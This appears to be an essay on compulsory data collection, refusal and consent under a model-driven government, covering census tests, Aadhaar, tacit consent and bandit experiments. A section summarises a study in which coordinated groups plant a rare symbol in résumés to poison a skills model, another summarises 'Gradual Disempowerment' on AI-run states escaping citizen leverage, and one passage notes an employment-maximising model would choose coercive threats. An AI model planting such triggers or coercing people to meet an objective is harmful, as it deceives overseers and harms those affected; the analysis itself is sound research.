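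Two governments have tried removing the legal duty to answer while keeping nearly everything else the same. At the request of Congress, the US Census Bureau made the American Community Survey voluntary in a test from March to June 2003. The bureau sends this survey to a random sample of addresses, telephones households that don't reply, and then visits one in three of those that still haven't answered. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) compared the results with those of the compulsory survey a year earlier.

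Cooperation by post fell by more than 20 percentage points. But interviewers who visited people at home persuaded many of them to answer, and the final response rate, weighted to allow for the homes they didn't visit, fell only from nearly 98% to about 93%. People who took part still answered over 94% of the required questions, as many as before.

The main drawback was financial, since a home visit cost about ten times as much as collecting data by post or telephone. To get the same 2.2 million interviews from a voluntary survey, the bureau would have had to increase its initial sample from 3 million addresses to 3.7 million. This would have raised the annual cost by 38%, from $155 million to $214 million. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives a later estimate of the increase, $66.5 million a year as of fiscal 2011. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community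 Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* acknowledges that the test wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else that changed between 2002 and 2003 could have affected the results.

More money wouldn't have solved every problem. When the survey was voluntary, fewer than half of Black and Hispanic households completed it by post or telephone. Since the bureau visited only some of the rest, it got fewer interviews from these groups, and Griffin and colleagues warned that the data on them would be less reliable. The switch to voluntary answers affected white households most, but they had started from a much higher level of cooperation.

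In 2010, Canada's government ordered Statistics Canada to replace the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *2014 Spring Report of the Auditor General of Canada Chapter 8* (2014). The agency increased its sample from 3 million households to 4.5 million and concentrated its reminders on areas where it expected a poor response. The response rate still fell from 94% in 2006 to 69% in 2011, according to testimony to the House of Commons of Canada. The larger sample kept the number of responses similar, but the agency warned users that the new figures for low-income households weren't directly comparable with the old ones. It also published no local estimates for more than 1,100 communities with 3% of the population, according to a witness's committee testimony published by openparliament.ca. In 2006, reliable data had been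 missing for only 1%.

For the country as a whole, the results were better than the response rate might suggest. Post (2013), in *Evaluating Data Quality in a Large Voluntary Survey*, estimated the error that missing answers left in counts of people by birthplace after the agency's adjustments. The error was 0.3% for people born in Canada, 0.4% for China, 1% for Britain and Ireland, and 1.9% for India. For the Philippines it was 8.1%, and nobody could say why. A model relying on these figures would have been noticeably wrong about people born in the Philippines, though about right for nearly everyone else.

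Post could measure these errors only because the previous survey had been compulsory. His colleagues looked up what people who ignored the voluntary survey had written on their 2006 census forms. He pointed out that if the 2016 survey were voluntary too, the agency would have no compulsory survey from 2011 to check it against. The government brought back the compulsory form for 2016. The Government of Canada's *2016 Census response rate exceeds 98 percent* (2016) reports an overall response rate of 98.4%, and Statistics Canada's *More than a century of censuses in Canada* gives the long form's rate as 97.8%.

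The case for compulsion has become stronger since these tests, because fewer people now answer surveys. The response rate for the US Current Population Survey, which produces the unemployment rate, fell from over 90% in 2010, according to the Economics Observatory, to 64% in November 2025, according to Brookings. The British Labour Force Survey's rate fell from 36.2% in early 2020 to 16.7% in early 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex A*. Britain tried to reverse the decline without compulsion by raising the payment to households from £10 to £50, hiring interviewers and returning to face-to-face visits. The Office for National Statistics put the response rate for Great Britain at 25.1% in the first quarter of 2026, although the regulator lists 33.4% for the same quarter.

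These surveys measure how many people have jobs, so a model that relied on them could produce a wrong estimate of how well its policies work. At a response rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.05, the error would be 4.3 points. This is smaller than the 10-point gap between schemes A and B, but probably larger than the gap between many real policies.

### Why refusing may protect nobody

Refusing to supply data can make practically no difference to what a model predicts about a person. Suppose 10,000 people who volunteered their data were over 55, lived in the same region and had been out of work for two years when they joined scheme A, and 2,000 of them found a job. A woman with the same profile refuses to supply her employment record. The benefit office already knows her age, her address and how long she has claimed, so the model still gives her a 20% chance of finding work on A. If she had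 volunteered her data and reported that she had found a job, the estimate would have risen by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Her refusal keeps some things private, such as an illness that appears only in her own records. But the government can still make a usable guess about her from the data of people who consented, and she can't withdraw their consent. If all 10,000 had refused, the guess would have had to rely on people in other regions or age groups, and might have been poor. Refusal therefore works only when many similar people refuse together, and even then it may leave them with a worse scheme instead of more privacy.

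A government can also look people up in records it already holds. Statistics Canada did this with people who ignored its voluntary survey. It took their names and ages from the short census form, which was still compulsory, and used them to find those people's earlier answers. Post describes the permission for this as "largely implicit". Census forms told people that the agency might use their answers to improve its own processes, and an internal committee had to approve each project. The agency used the results to judge the quality of its statistics and made no decisions about the people it looked up.

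The jobseeker model might not need a survey if existing records can show who is in work. Meng mentions American unemployment insurance records, which cover the wages of more than 90% of the workforce because the law requires employers to report them. These records leave out some workers, such as federal employees, so the model would wrongly count a jobseeker who joined a federal agency as having failed to find work.

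### Old records in a new model

A Danish research project called RISK reused child protection data to build a model meant to help social workers judge which children were at risk of maltreatment. Ratner and Thylstrup (2024), in *Citizens’ data afterlives*, followed the project from 2021 to 2023. The model was trained on every child protection referral that Danish municipalities registered between April 2016 and December 2017, which came to 173,044 referrals about 90,644 children.

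Teachers, doctors and others made these referrals to get help for a particular child, not to train a model. After scandals in which municipalities had failed to act on reports of sexual abuse, a new law required them to send data on referrals to a national archive. The minister hoped they would use it to compare their performance with their neighbours'. The researchers used the same records to build a model for scoring families. They worked with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, and needed ethical approval for access. These safeguards protected the identities of the families in the archive but didn't give them a say in whether their histories should help to score others.

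One of the data scientists saw the archive's national coverage as a major advantage and said, "we have complete data". In Meng's formula, complete data make the error zero. But the archive didn't record maltreatment, so the researchers trained the model to predict whether the authorities would place a child in care within a year. A university student who tested the model found that it gave a sexually abused two-year-old a risk score of 7 and a twelve-year-old a score of 10. Danish authorities tend to remove older children more often, so the model scored older children as being in more danger. Forcing more families to supply data would not have revealed this mistake, which the researchers corrected by ranking children only against others of the same age.

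The project's social work lead said that municipalities weren't allowed to merge data across their administrative units, so a model that relied on health or education records could never go into use. The researchers therefore left those records out of the model but used some of them afterwards to check it, such as by testing whether children with high scores later had more fractures or missed more school. They found that including the records would have improved the model's precision only slightly. This is a single project, but it suggests that governments shouldn't assume a model needs every record they can obtain.

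Testing for discrimination, however, required more data than the model used. The researchers excluded ethnicity and gender from the model, but they needed both to check whether its scores were biased, since other facts about a family could act as substitutes for them. A government that refused to collect people's ethnicity would therefore struggle to show that its model treated ethnic groups fairly. It could collect this information from a sample and keep it out of the model, as an independent statistics office might do with data on people's employment after a year.

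RISK never scored real cases. The researchers abandoned the live test because an earlier Danish model for child protection had caused a public controversy over surveillance and discrimination, and because they had become unsure whether their own model was legal.

Keeping statistics separate from decisions also encourages people to answer honestly. Statistics Canada promises to publish census answers only in aggregate, so a household has little to lose by admitting to undeclared work. A purely model-driven government would struggle to make this promise, because the system that learns from people's answers also decides what happens to them. A jobseeker who thought her answer might stop her benefit would have good reason to lie. The government could compel her to return the form, but Meng's formula works only if her answers are true.

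## Refusal, adaptation and consent

A jobseeker who has supplied accurate data can still refuse to attend the scheme the model assigns her. If many people refuse, the model learns more slowly, and a government might use this to justify forcing people to live under the assigned policy. The strength of that justification depends on how many people refuse and what the model can still learn from the rest.

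### Learning when people refuse

Suppose the benefit office uses a lottery to assign two equal groups, one to scheme A and the other to scheme B. If everyone attends their assigned scheme, 50% of the first group and 60% of the second find work, a gap of 10 percentage points. But suppose half the people assigned to B refuse and go on A instead. If they would have gained as much from B as everyone else, 60% of the attenders and 50% of the refusers find work. That makes 55% of everyone assigned to B, so the gap between the groups shrinks to 5 points.

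In general, if a share c of the people assigned to B take it up, the measured effect is c times the true effect. A smaller effect is harder to distinguish from chance. The random error in a comparison falls with the square root of the number of people, so halving the error takes four times as many. The sample must therefore grow by about 1/c². This table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

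| Share taking up B | Measured gap | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 385 |
| 80% | 8 points | 605 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 6,270 |
| 10% | 1 point | 39,200 |

Refusal is mainly a problem for small places and small groups. If everyone attended, the test would need 770 people, and a town with 2,000 jobseekers could run it. At 50% take-up it would need 3,120 people, which is more jobseekers than the town has, but a country with a million jobseekers could easily find them.

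Even with half the people refusing, the test measures what the government would gain by offering B to everyone and letting them decide. The 5-point gap means 50,000 more people in work out of a million. Dividing the gap by the take-up rate gives the effect on the people who attended, 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points. This calculation works if nobody in the other group gets onto B, and if the offer makes no difference to people who turn it down. The office must also count refusers as part of the group offered B. Attenders may be healthier or keener to work, so comparing them directly with refusers would be misleading.

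The test can't show how the refusers would have done on B. Suppose B's hours clash with the end of the school day, and many people refuse because they have children to collect. B might then get only 40% of the refusers into work. The results of the voluntary test would be the same whatever that figure was, since none of the refusers went on B. But if the government forced everyone onto B, 500,000 people would find work, compared with 550,000 under the voluntary offer.

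The office could learn about some of the refusers by offering travel expenses to a random selection of people. If this raised take-up from 50% to 70%, the office would learn how well B works for the extra 20%. It still wouldn't know how B would affect people who refuse whatever they are offered, but the government needs to know that only if it intends to force them onto B.

Learning is therefore a weak reason for compulsion in a large country, but the model's objective could be a stronger one. If the refusers would gain 10 points from B, a threat to stop their benefits could move up to 50,000 more people into work. A model set to maximise jobs would select the threat unless the law ruled it out.

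### How people change the data

Jobseekers who attend their schemes can also change what the model learns. Suppose old records show that people who applied for ten jobs a month did well on B, so the model gives them B places first. Once jobseekers find this out, many will send ten hopeless applications, and the number will no longer predict who does well. Strategic classification is the study of how to design decision rules when people adapt to them like this. A designer might raise the threshold to 15 applications or use something harder to fake, such as a course certificate, but either change would also burden honest applicants.

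The broader idea of performative prediction covers any prediction that changes the outcome it concerns, even if nobody is trying to game it. For example, extra police patrols can make a crime forecast look right, and retraining on the new records won't correct the mistake. If the benefit office gave less help to people with low scores, the jobseeker model could settle on predictions that fit the results they helped to produce, even if different predictions would have put more people in work.

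People can also plan their response together. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied groups whose members agree on how to alter their data before a company trains a model on it. The experiments used nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and a model that identified up to ten computing skills in each. The group inserted a rare symbol, a small dash, after every 20 words of its résumés and relabelled them with a skill of its choice. The model then attributed that skill to other résumés containing the symbol. This worked consistently when the group's résumés made up less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 of 25,000.

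Relabelling is the difficult part because people rarely control the official record of an outcome. When the group could alter only the text of résumés that already had the chosen skill, it needed about 10% of them, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill. Even then, it could get the skill onto the model's list but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction.

The jobseeker model would probably be closer to this harder case, since employers report who is in work. People who had found work through B could add an odd phrase to their online profiles, so that later applicants who used the same phrase would get B places. If the 10% figure applied here, 60,000 of B's 600,000 successful participants would have to join in. The government could then defeat them by deleting the phrase or replacing free text with tick boxes. The experiment included no such countermeasures.

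A group this size would also struggle to recruit members. Hardt and colleagues assume that people who stay out still get part of the benefit. Suppose they get 80% of it, and joining takes each member 10 points of effort. Joining gains them the other 20%, so it is worthwhile only if the group's success is worth more than 50 points to them. Until the group is big enough to achieve that much, everyone does better by waiting for others to join. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which studies collective action against models trained with privacy protections, also lists free-riding among the obstacles.

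Ben-Dov and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that the learning algorithm also strongly affects how much a group can achieve. Jobseekers who don't know how the government trains its model therefore can't tell how many members they need. *Sync or Sink* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) consider several groups acting at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), presented as the first theory of this situation, relates the outcome to the groups' sizes and to how far their aims agree. Here, the majority of jobseekers is nine times as large as the minority and wants a different scheme.

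### Aadhaar and the cost of refusing

All these tactics depend on people being able to withhold something without serious hardship. India's Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to biometric data such as fingerprints, shows how a state can make refusal very difficult without ordering everyone to enrol. Aadhaar identifies people rather than choosing policies, but a model-driven government could use the same kind of pressure.

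By 2018, people needed Aadhaar for much of India's benefits system, including food rations and fuel subsidies for the poor, according to Privacy International's *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar*. Its use had also spread to SIM cards and bank accounts. These requirements compelled people to supply data, and the penalty for refusing was the loss of food, money or services.

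India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act on 26 September 2018 but struck down parts of it. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act*, the majority allowed the state to require Aadhaar for subsidies, benefits and services, and to make people link it to their tax numbers. It rejected compulsory links with bank accounts and mobile phones. Examination bodies couldn't require Aadhaar. A national schooling scheme couldn't require it either, because the majority regarded elementary education as an entitlement rather than a benefit. Parents had to consent to a child's enrolment, and the child could opt out on reaching adulthood.

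The majority asked whether each requirement had a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate method. Justice A. K. Sikri, who wrote its opinion, balanced personal autonomy against the dignity that state help gives to poor people. As a result, some people lose far more by refusing than others. A labourer who relies on subsidised grain has to give it up, while a shopkeeper who needs no subsidies can keep her phone and bank account without Aadhaar, though she may need it for her taxes. In his dissent, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud held the whole programme unconstitutional. He wrote that dignity "cannot be made dependent on algorithms" and objected that failures of the technology had denied people benefits through no fault of their own.

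*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) uses randomised and natural experiments to study stricter biometric checks in the food ration system in the state of Jharkhand. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

Economists disagree about how to weigh these results. Drèze and colleagues, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, called the researchers' summary misleading and described the reforms as "pain without gain". They argued that one short-lived phase of the reforms didn't significantly change this diagnosis. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation, but they too take the exclusions seriously. They put safeguards first among the five policy suggestions they draw from over a decade of research on biometric checks.

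A model trained on ration records could easily misclassify such failures. One household might have fingerprints that the scanner couldn't match, another might object to giving them, and a third might no longer need grain. The records would show all three as having collected nothing. If the model treated them all as no longer needing grain, it would allocate less to the places where the scanners worked worst.

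### Whether staying counts as consent

A government might reply that residents have already agreed to its rules, including its conditions for benefits, by remaining in the country. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that political power over a person requires that person's consent. Few people have ever expressly consented to their government, so Locke relied on tacit consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) quotes his claim that the "very being of anyone within the territories" of a government is enough.

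Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that people can consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. Most people grow up thinking they owe obedience to their country by birth, so they don't see staying as a decision. Leaving may also be impossible in practice. Hume asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages is free to emigrate. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. By Locke's reasoning, the man consents to the captain's authority by staying on board.

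Hume thought the clearest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. A model-driven government would weaken even this case. If the model's policies change every few months, an immigrant can't know in advance which rules she'll live under. At most, she can agree to whatever policies the model produces, which is a much larger concession than accepting known laws.

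A. John Simmons, an American philosopher, made Hume's objection more precise. According to the notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, he defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. Silence can count as consent only if people know that someone is asking for their consent, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when that period ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy, and its consequences can't be extremely harmful to them.

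Living in a country meets none of these conditions for most people. Nobody sets a period for objections, and emigration is neither easy nor harmless. IAPSS, an association of political science students, applies the conditions to taking ownership of property and finds no point at which the new owner could dissent. She could only leave the deed unsigned and probably lose the property to the state.

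A benefit office could meet Simmons's conditions for a single decision. It could write to a jobseeker in January, saying that she'll move to scheme B on 1 March unless she ticks a box and returns the form, and that she'll keep her full benefit either way. If she has read and understood the letter, her silence is reasonable evidence of consent. A letter that threatened to stop her benefit if she refused would fail the last condition. Even without the threat, her silence covers only the move to B and doesn't give the office a right to choose her next scheme.

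Some philosophers still defend tacit consent. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) reads Locke as treating residence as a reasonable presumption of consent that evidence can overturn. A resident who publicly rejected the model's authority would presumably overturn it, so this argument helps the government least with the people most likely to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Steinberger's view that people consent through ordinary activities such as voting, calling the police or using a public library. For Mark Murphy, a person consents when she lets someone else's practical judgements, or a set of rules, replace her own in some area of life. A jobseeker who happily leaves the choice of scheme to the model consents in this sense, but one who attends because she needs the money does not.

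Hypothetical consent doesn't depend on how hard it is to leave, but nobody has actually agreed to anything. David Estlund tries to solve this problem with his theory of normative consent. He argues that if it would be wrong for a person to refuse consent to an authority, her refusal has no effect and she must obey anyway. A supporter of the model could say that it is wrong to refuse consent to a government that puts 100,000 more people in work. The supporter would then have to show why it is wrong, and that reason would justify the government's authority without consent.

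Simmons (2019) notes in *Obligation, political* that many theorists have moved away from consent for these reasons. One alternative is fair play, the principle that people who benefit from a joint enterprise should bear their share of its burdens. Under this principle, a jobseeker who refuses every scheme but gets better services because the model has learned from other people may look like a free rider. But George Klosko, the principle's leading defender, also requires benefits and burdens to be distributed fairly. If everyone had to go on B, the disadvantaged minority would have 8,000 fewer jobs than under A, so its members could reasonably say that the arrangement does not meet this requirement.

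### Opting in, payment and the right to leave

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Beran proposed that a state seek express consent by formally inviting its members to accept an obligation to obey the law. Those who declined could emigrate, secede with like-minded people, or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. Critics doubt that these options would make acceptance truly voluntary. For example, a woman who would have to leave her job and her parents to live among the dissenters if she declined might well accept just to avoid leaving them.

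A government could reduce this pressure by letting the model govern only one new town, initially open only to people who chose to move there. These first residents would resemble Hume's foreigner, and they could go home if they disliked the results. Their children, however, would be born under the model's rule. Hume observed that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so a new generation never gets to choose its government all at once. The town could ask each resident for consent at eighteen and pay the moving costs of those who refused, but they would still be leaving their families. The model's data would also come mostly from people who like being governed by models, which limits the town's use as a test for the rest of the country.

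Paying people to take part avoids this upheaval and helps the model learn. If a bonus raised take-up of B from 50% to 80%, a test would need 605 people in each group instead of 1,560. But a bonus and a penalty can produce the same payments. Suppose the office pays a benefit of £400 a month and adds £100 for anyone who attends B. This gives everyone the same money as a benefit of £500 with a £100 deduction for anyone who stays away. The bonus is an offer only if jobseekers were entitled to £400 to begin with. A government could disguise a threat by cutting the benefit from £500 to £400 one year and introducing the bonus the next. Payment is therefore a convincing route to consent only if the basic benefit is enough to live on and the model can't change it.

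A right to leave the model's scheme and keep the benefit would give people a more secure choice, but caseworkers would have to handle their cases instead. If the ministry kept enough caseworkers for 50,000 cases a year, only 5% of a million jobseekers could use the right in any year.

A right to refuse is harder to grant where one person's refusal affects everyone else. If people could opt out of a tax set by the model, those who owed the most would have the strongest reason to do so, and everyone else would have to pay more or accept fewer services. Rules on pollution and epidemics raise the same problem. A government could therefore get real consent for many individual services and still have to coerce people in taxation and public health, as existing governments do.

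### When the state no longer needs people's cooperation

Even a legal right to refuse depends on the government continuing to respect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need their citizens' work. That work provides tax revenue, and people staff the police, the army and the offices that apply the law. If AI took over most of this work, refusal would affect the state much less, because a strike would stop fewer services and there would be fewer soldiers and officials who could refuse an order.

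Kulveit and colleagues mainly compare a state that lives on the profits of AI to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Rentier governments need less tax from their citizens and can use this income to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-funded state to be similarly free to ignore its population. It could also use AI surveillance to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Such a state might look successful, with less crime, less corruption and better services. Elections might continue too, while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law was.

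The experience of oil states doesn't fully support this prediction. Norway had free elections and a working tax system before it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained a democracy. Similarly, most pensioners no longer work, but governments court them because they vote. Both cases suggest that political institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But Norway still relies on people to run its courts and police, and pensioners' votes count because human officials carry out the results. Neither case shows what would happen if software also did those jobs.

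Another reply is that the change may never go so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while states still needed millions of workers and officials, citizens would keep much of their leverage. The forecast by Kulveit and colleagues therefore depends on how much human work AI eventually replaces.

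A purely model-driven government would also differ from a ruler who protects citizens only for their taxes. If its model were set to maximise employment, the government would keep trying to find people jobs even if the treasury no longer needed the revenue. The danger comes from whoever can change that objective. If a cabinet could replace "people in work" with "lowest cost to the treasury", and nobody could penalise it for doing so, jobseekers would have to rely on the cabinet's goodwill.

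Such a government would still need information about the results of its policies, so people might gain some leverage by withholding or changing their data as they lost the leverage of their labour. *Crowding Out The Noise* describes data strikes and coordinated changes to data as "data leverage". This is probably a weak substitute for the power to stop work. A rail strike halts the trains the same day, while a data strike makes a model's estimates less accurate over months, and it works only if enough people join and the government can't get the same facts from employers or banks. Jobseekers on benefits already have little labour to withhold, and a data strike would be risky for them if the benefits office could stop their payments for leaving a form blank.

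## How a governing model would learn from harm

Even if every jobseeker told the truth and attended the assigned scheme, the records would show only what happened under the policy the government applied. A woman who went on scheme A and is still out of work six months later might have found a job on scheme B, but her record can't show whether she would have. The model can estimate how people like her do on B only if some of them go on B. The government therefore has to try an option on some people to learn how well it works, and those people may end up worse off.

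### Outcomes that nobody observes

The selective labels problem arises when past decisions determine which people have a usable outcome, or label, in the data. Bail is the standard example. An American judge deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail wants to know whether he would come back to court if released. The court finds out only if the judge releases him, because guards bring jailed defendants to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes that the problem affects any system whose earlier decisions screened people in or out.

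The group with no recorded outcome can be large. In the bail records used by *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of these failed to appear in court. Judges set bail for the other 31%, and just over half of those defendants stayed in jail. Nobody knows how these defendants, about 17 in every 100, would have behaved if released, and they outnumber the defendants known to have missed court.

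*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Defendants denied bail are held in jail, so only 0.01% of them had failed to appear, usually for a reason such as escape or death. A model trained on these outcomes without adjustment will learn to rate the defendants judges trusted least as the most likely to appear.

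The researchers compared five ways of handling such cases. A designer can keep the recorded appearances, count every detention as a failure to appear, leave the detained people out, leave them out but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them, or copy each detained person's outcome from similar people who were free. Each method relies on an assumption that nobody can check. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice between three types of model did. Counting detentions as failures can also create a loop in which the model recommends detaining people who resemble past detainees, and their detentions enter the data as further failures.

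Replacing the judges with a single model could widen the gap in the data. Judges disagree, so a lenient judge will release some men whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the court learns what they do when free. If a model with a fixed rule detains everyone with the same record, the court can no longer learn what such people do when free, unless the model is designed to release a few.

### What a trial costs

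A benefit office can fill the gap by assigning jobseekers to A or B by lottery. The usual statistical standard requires 385 people on each scheme, if everyone attends. About 38 fewer people find work than if all 770 had gone on B. Nobody can identify these 38 afterwards, because anyone who did not find work on A might not have found it on B either. Without a trial, the office might leave all one million jobseekers on A, and 100,000 fewer would find work than on B.

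If the office adopts whichever scheme did better in a trial of this size, chance will lead it to pick A, the worse scheme, about once in 400 trials. Each such mistake means about 100,000 fewer jobs, an average loss of about 250 per trial. If the trial were twice as large, its participants would lose another 38 jobs, but the average loss from mistakes would fall to about 4. A government that wanted to minimise total job losses would therefore expose more people to the worse scheme than the usual statistical standard requires.

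### A learner that keeps adapting

A model can keep testing two schemes, shifting people towards the one that looks better as results come in while still trying the other occasionally. This is known as a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying an option that may be worse in order to learn how well it works is called exploration. The model's "regret" is the number of successes it loses compared with using the best option from the start.

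In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how low regret can go and described a strategy that reaches it in the long run, according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017). Out of T people, the learner must put at least roughly this many on the worse scheme:

people on the worse scheme = ln T / KL

Here ln T is the natural logarithm of T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average result gives for telling two success rates apart. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the formula for rates p and q:

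KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the jobseeker example, p is A's true rate of 0.5, and q is 0.6, the rate A would need to match B. Each person who finds work through A is slight evidence for 60%, because that result is 1.2 times as likely at 60% as at 50%. Each person who doesn't is slightly stronger evidence for 50%, because that result is 1.25 times as likely at 50%. The two nearly cancel out, so each person adds an average of only 0.0204 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio for 50% over 60%. For that ratio to reach a million to one, its log must reach 13.8, so the model must put about 13.8/0.0204, or 680 people, on A. About 68 fewer of them would find work than if they had been put on B.

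The cost depends on how close the schemes are. With A at 50% and one million jobseekers, the formula gives:

| B's success rate | KL | People who go on A | Jobs lost | Jobs lost if everyone stays on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0204 | 680 | 68 | 100,000 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 2,750 | 137 | 50,000 |
| 52% | 0.0008 | 17,300 | 345 | 20,000 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 69,000 | 690 | 10,000 |

Each person on scheme A loses less when the schemes are similar, but the model needs so many more people to tell the schemes apart that the total loss rises.

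The limit applies only to learners that do well whatever the true rates are. A model that always chose B without testing it would lose nothing here, but would lose 100,000 jobs if the two rates were swapped. The limit is also asymptotic, as *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) points out. It describes what happens as T grows without end, so for a million people, 680 is a guide rather than an exact minimum. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) derives separate limits for small values of T.

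A more serious difficulty for governments is that the calculation assumes each result arrives before the next person needs a scheme. Suppose one million jobseekers register evenly over a year and results take six months. Half a million will have joined before the first results arrive. If the model splits them equally between the two schemes, 250,000 go on A and 25,000 jobs are lost. Making people wait for a small trial to finish would avoid most of this loss, but would leave them without help for six months.

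The calculation also assumes that success rates never change. Researchers who expect change can set a minimum share for every option. In 2019, Caria and colleagues ran an adaptive experiment in Jordan with 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanian citizens. Their algorithm assigned each person to one of four groups, including one that received advice on job interviews and another that received a planning calendar and reminders. Each person always had at least a 5% chance of being assigned to each group. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) reanalyses the data and puts the improvement for the Syrian refugees at 8.3 percentage points after two months. A 5% minimum in the jobseeker example would keep 50,000 people in every million on A and lose 5,000 jobs, far more than 68, but the model would detect it if A became the better scheme.

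### Harms that a small trial misses

Suppose scheme B involves physical work that seriously injures 1 participant in 10,000. A trial with 385 people on B has less than a 4% chance of including an injury. It would need about 30,000 people on B to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the government relies on the small trial and puts a million people on B, it can expect about 100 injuries.

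Seeing one case doesn't prove that B caused it, either. If 1 in 10,000 jobseekers would suffer such an injury anyway and B doubles the risk, an experiment needs about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few experiments are that large. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports that France's public employment service invited 375,000 jobseekers to join a voluntary study in October 2023, and 52,465 enrolled. Putting half of those who enrolled on B would give a good chance of seeing at least one injury, but little chance of showing that B had doubled the risk. In practice, a government would learn about such a harm only after adopting the policy, and only if it kept counting injuries.

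Other effects take time to appear. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that recommends where in Switzerland refugees should live. For half of about 2,000 cases (individuals or families), the software recommended the canton that best served its goal of raising overall employment. For the other half, it picked a canton at random under the same quotas. An ethics board waived informed consent because the trial was part of routine placement. Employment in the two groups was almost the same during the first year, but after three years the share of cases with an adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher in the group with optimised recommendations. A governing model that measured employment only at six months would have found no benefit and might have abandoned the system. It could also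 keep a harmful policy if the damage took three years to appear.

Results can also change when a policy spreads to everyone. Suppose half of B's extra successes come from participants taking jobs that other jobseekers would have got. A trial of 770 people would still show a gap of about 10 points, because most of the people who lost out would be outside it. Moving a million people onto B would raise employment by 50,000 instead of 100,000. The Swiss trial gave each group its own quota of places, so the groups couldn't compete for those, but refugees in the same canton could still compete for the same jobs. A government could capture these spillovers by assigning whole towns to A or B, but small effects would be harder to detect because it would be comparing dozens of towns instead of hundreds of thousands of people.

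Some harms can't be undone. The bandit calculation counts every failure as one lost job and assumes the model can switch the next person to B. That switch doesn't help a jobseeker who loses her home after the model stops her benefit. A policy that affects everyone at once is riskier still. A government that closes all of a country's coal mines in the same year has no unaffected miners for comparison, and it may be unable to reopen flooded pits if the results are bad.

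### Exploratory harm and error harm

The 38 jobs lost in the trial are exploratory harm, which falls on people who get a worse option so that the model can learn. Error harm comes from an unplanned mistake, and the record of that mistake later helps to improve the model. In the first round of the original jobseeker example, poor data led the model to overrate A, and the 100,000 jobs lost as a result are error harm.

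A government can limit exploratory harm in advance by deciding how many people to expose, which risks to exclude and when to stop, but it can't limit the harm from an unforeseen error in this way. The model may also learn much less from an error than from exploration. Putting a million people on scheme A produced no evidence about scheme B, while a trial with 385 people on each scheme would have tested B directly.

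The line between an experiment and a mistake is less clear when a ministry launches an untested scheme nationwide and promises to fix problems as they arise. The ministry doesn't plan the individual mistakes, but it expects some and intends to learn from them. Even if it calls the launch a rollout, the scheme exposes as many people as a nationwide experiment would. Whether a government may impose either kind of harm is a separate, moral question, but the answer depends partly on whether it could have learned the same thing without harming anyone.

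### Learning from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses records from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Suppose caseworkers sent 900 jobseekers with a long-term illness to B and 100 to A. Of the 100 on A, 50 found work. To estimate how many would have found work if all 1,000 had gone to A, the model counts each of the 100 ten times, which gives 500. The same method gives 420 for B, so A looks better for this group.

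This causes no new harm, but it works only if the 100 people on A resembled the other 900. If caseworkers sent the healthiest people to A and didn't record why, the estimate for A will be too high. If they sent nobody to A, there are no outcomes to count. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the underlying difficulty: the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

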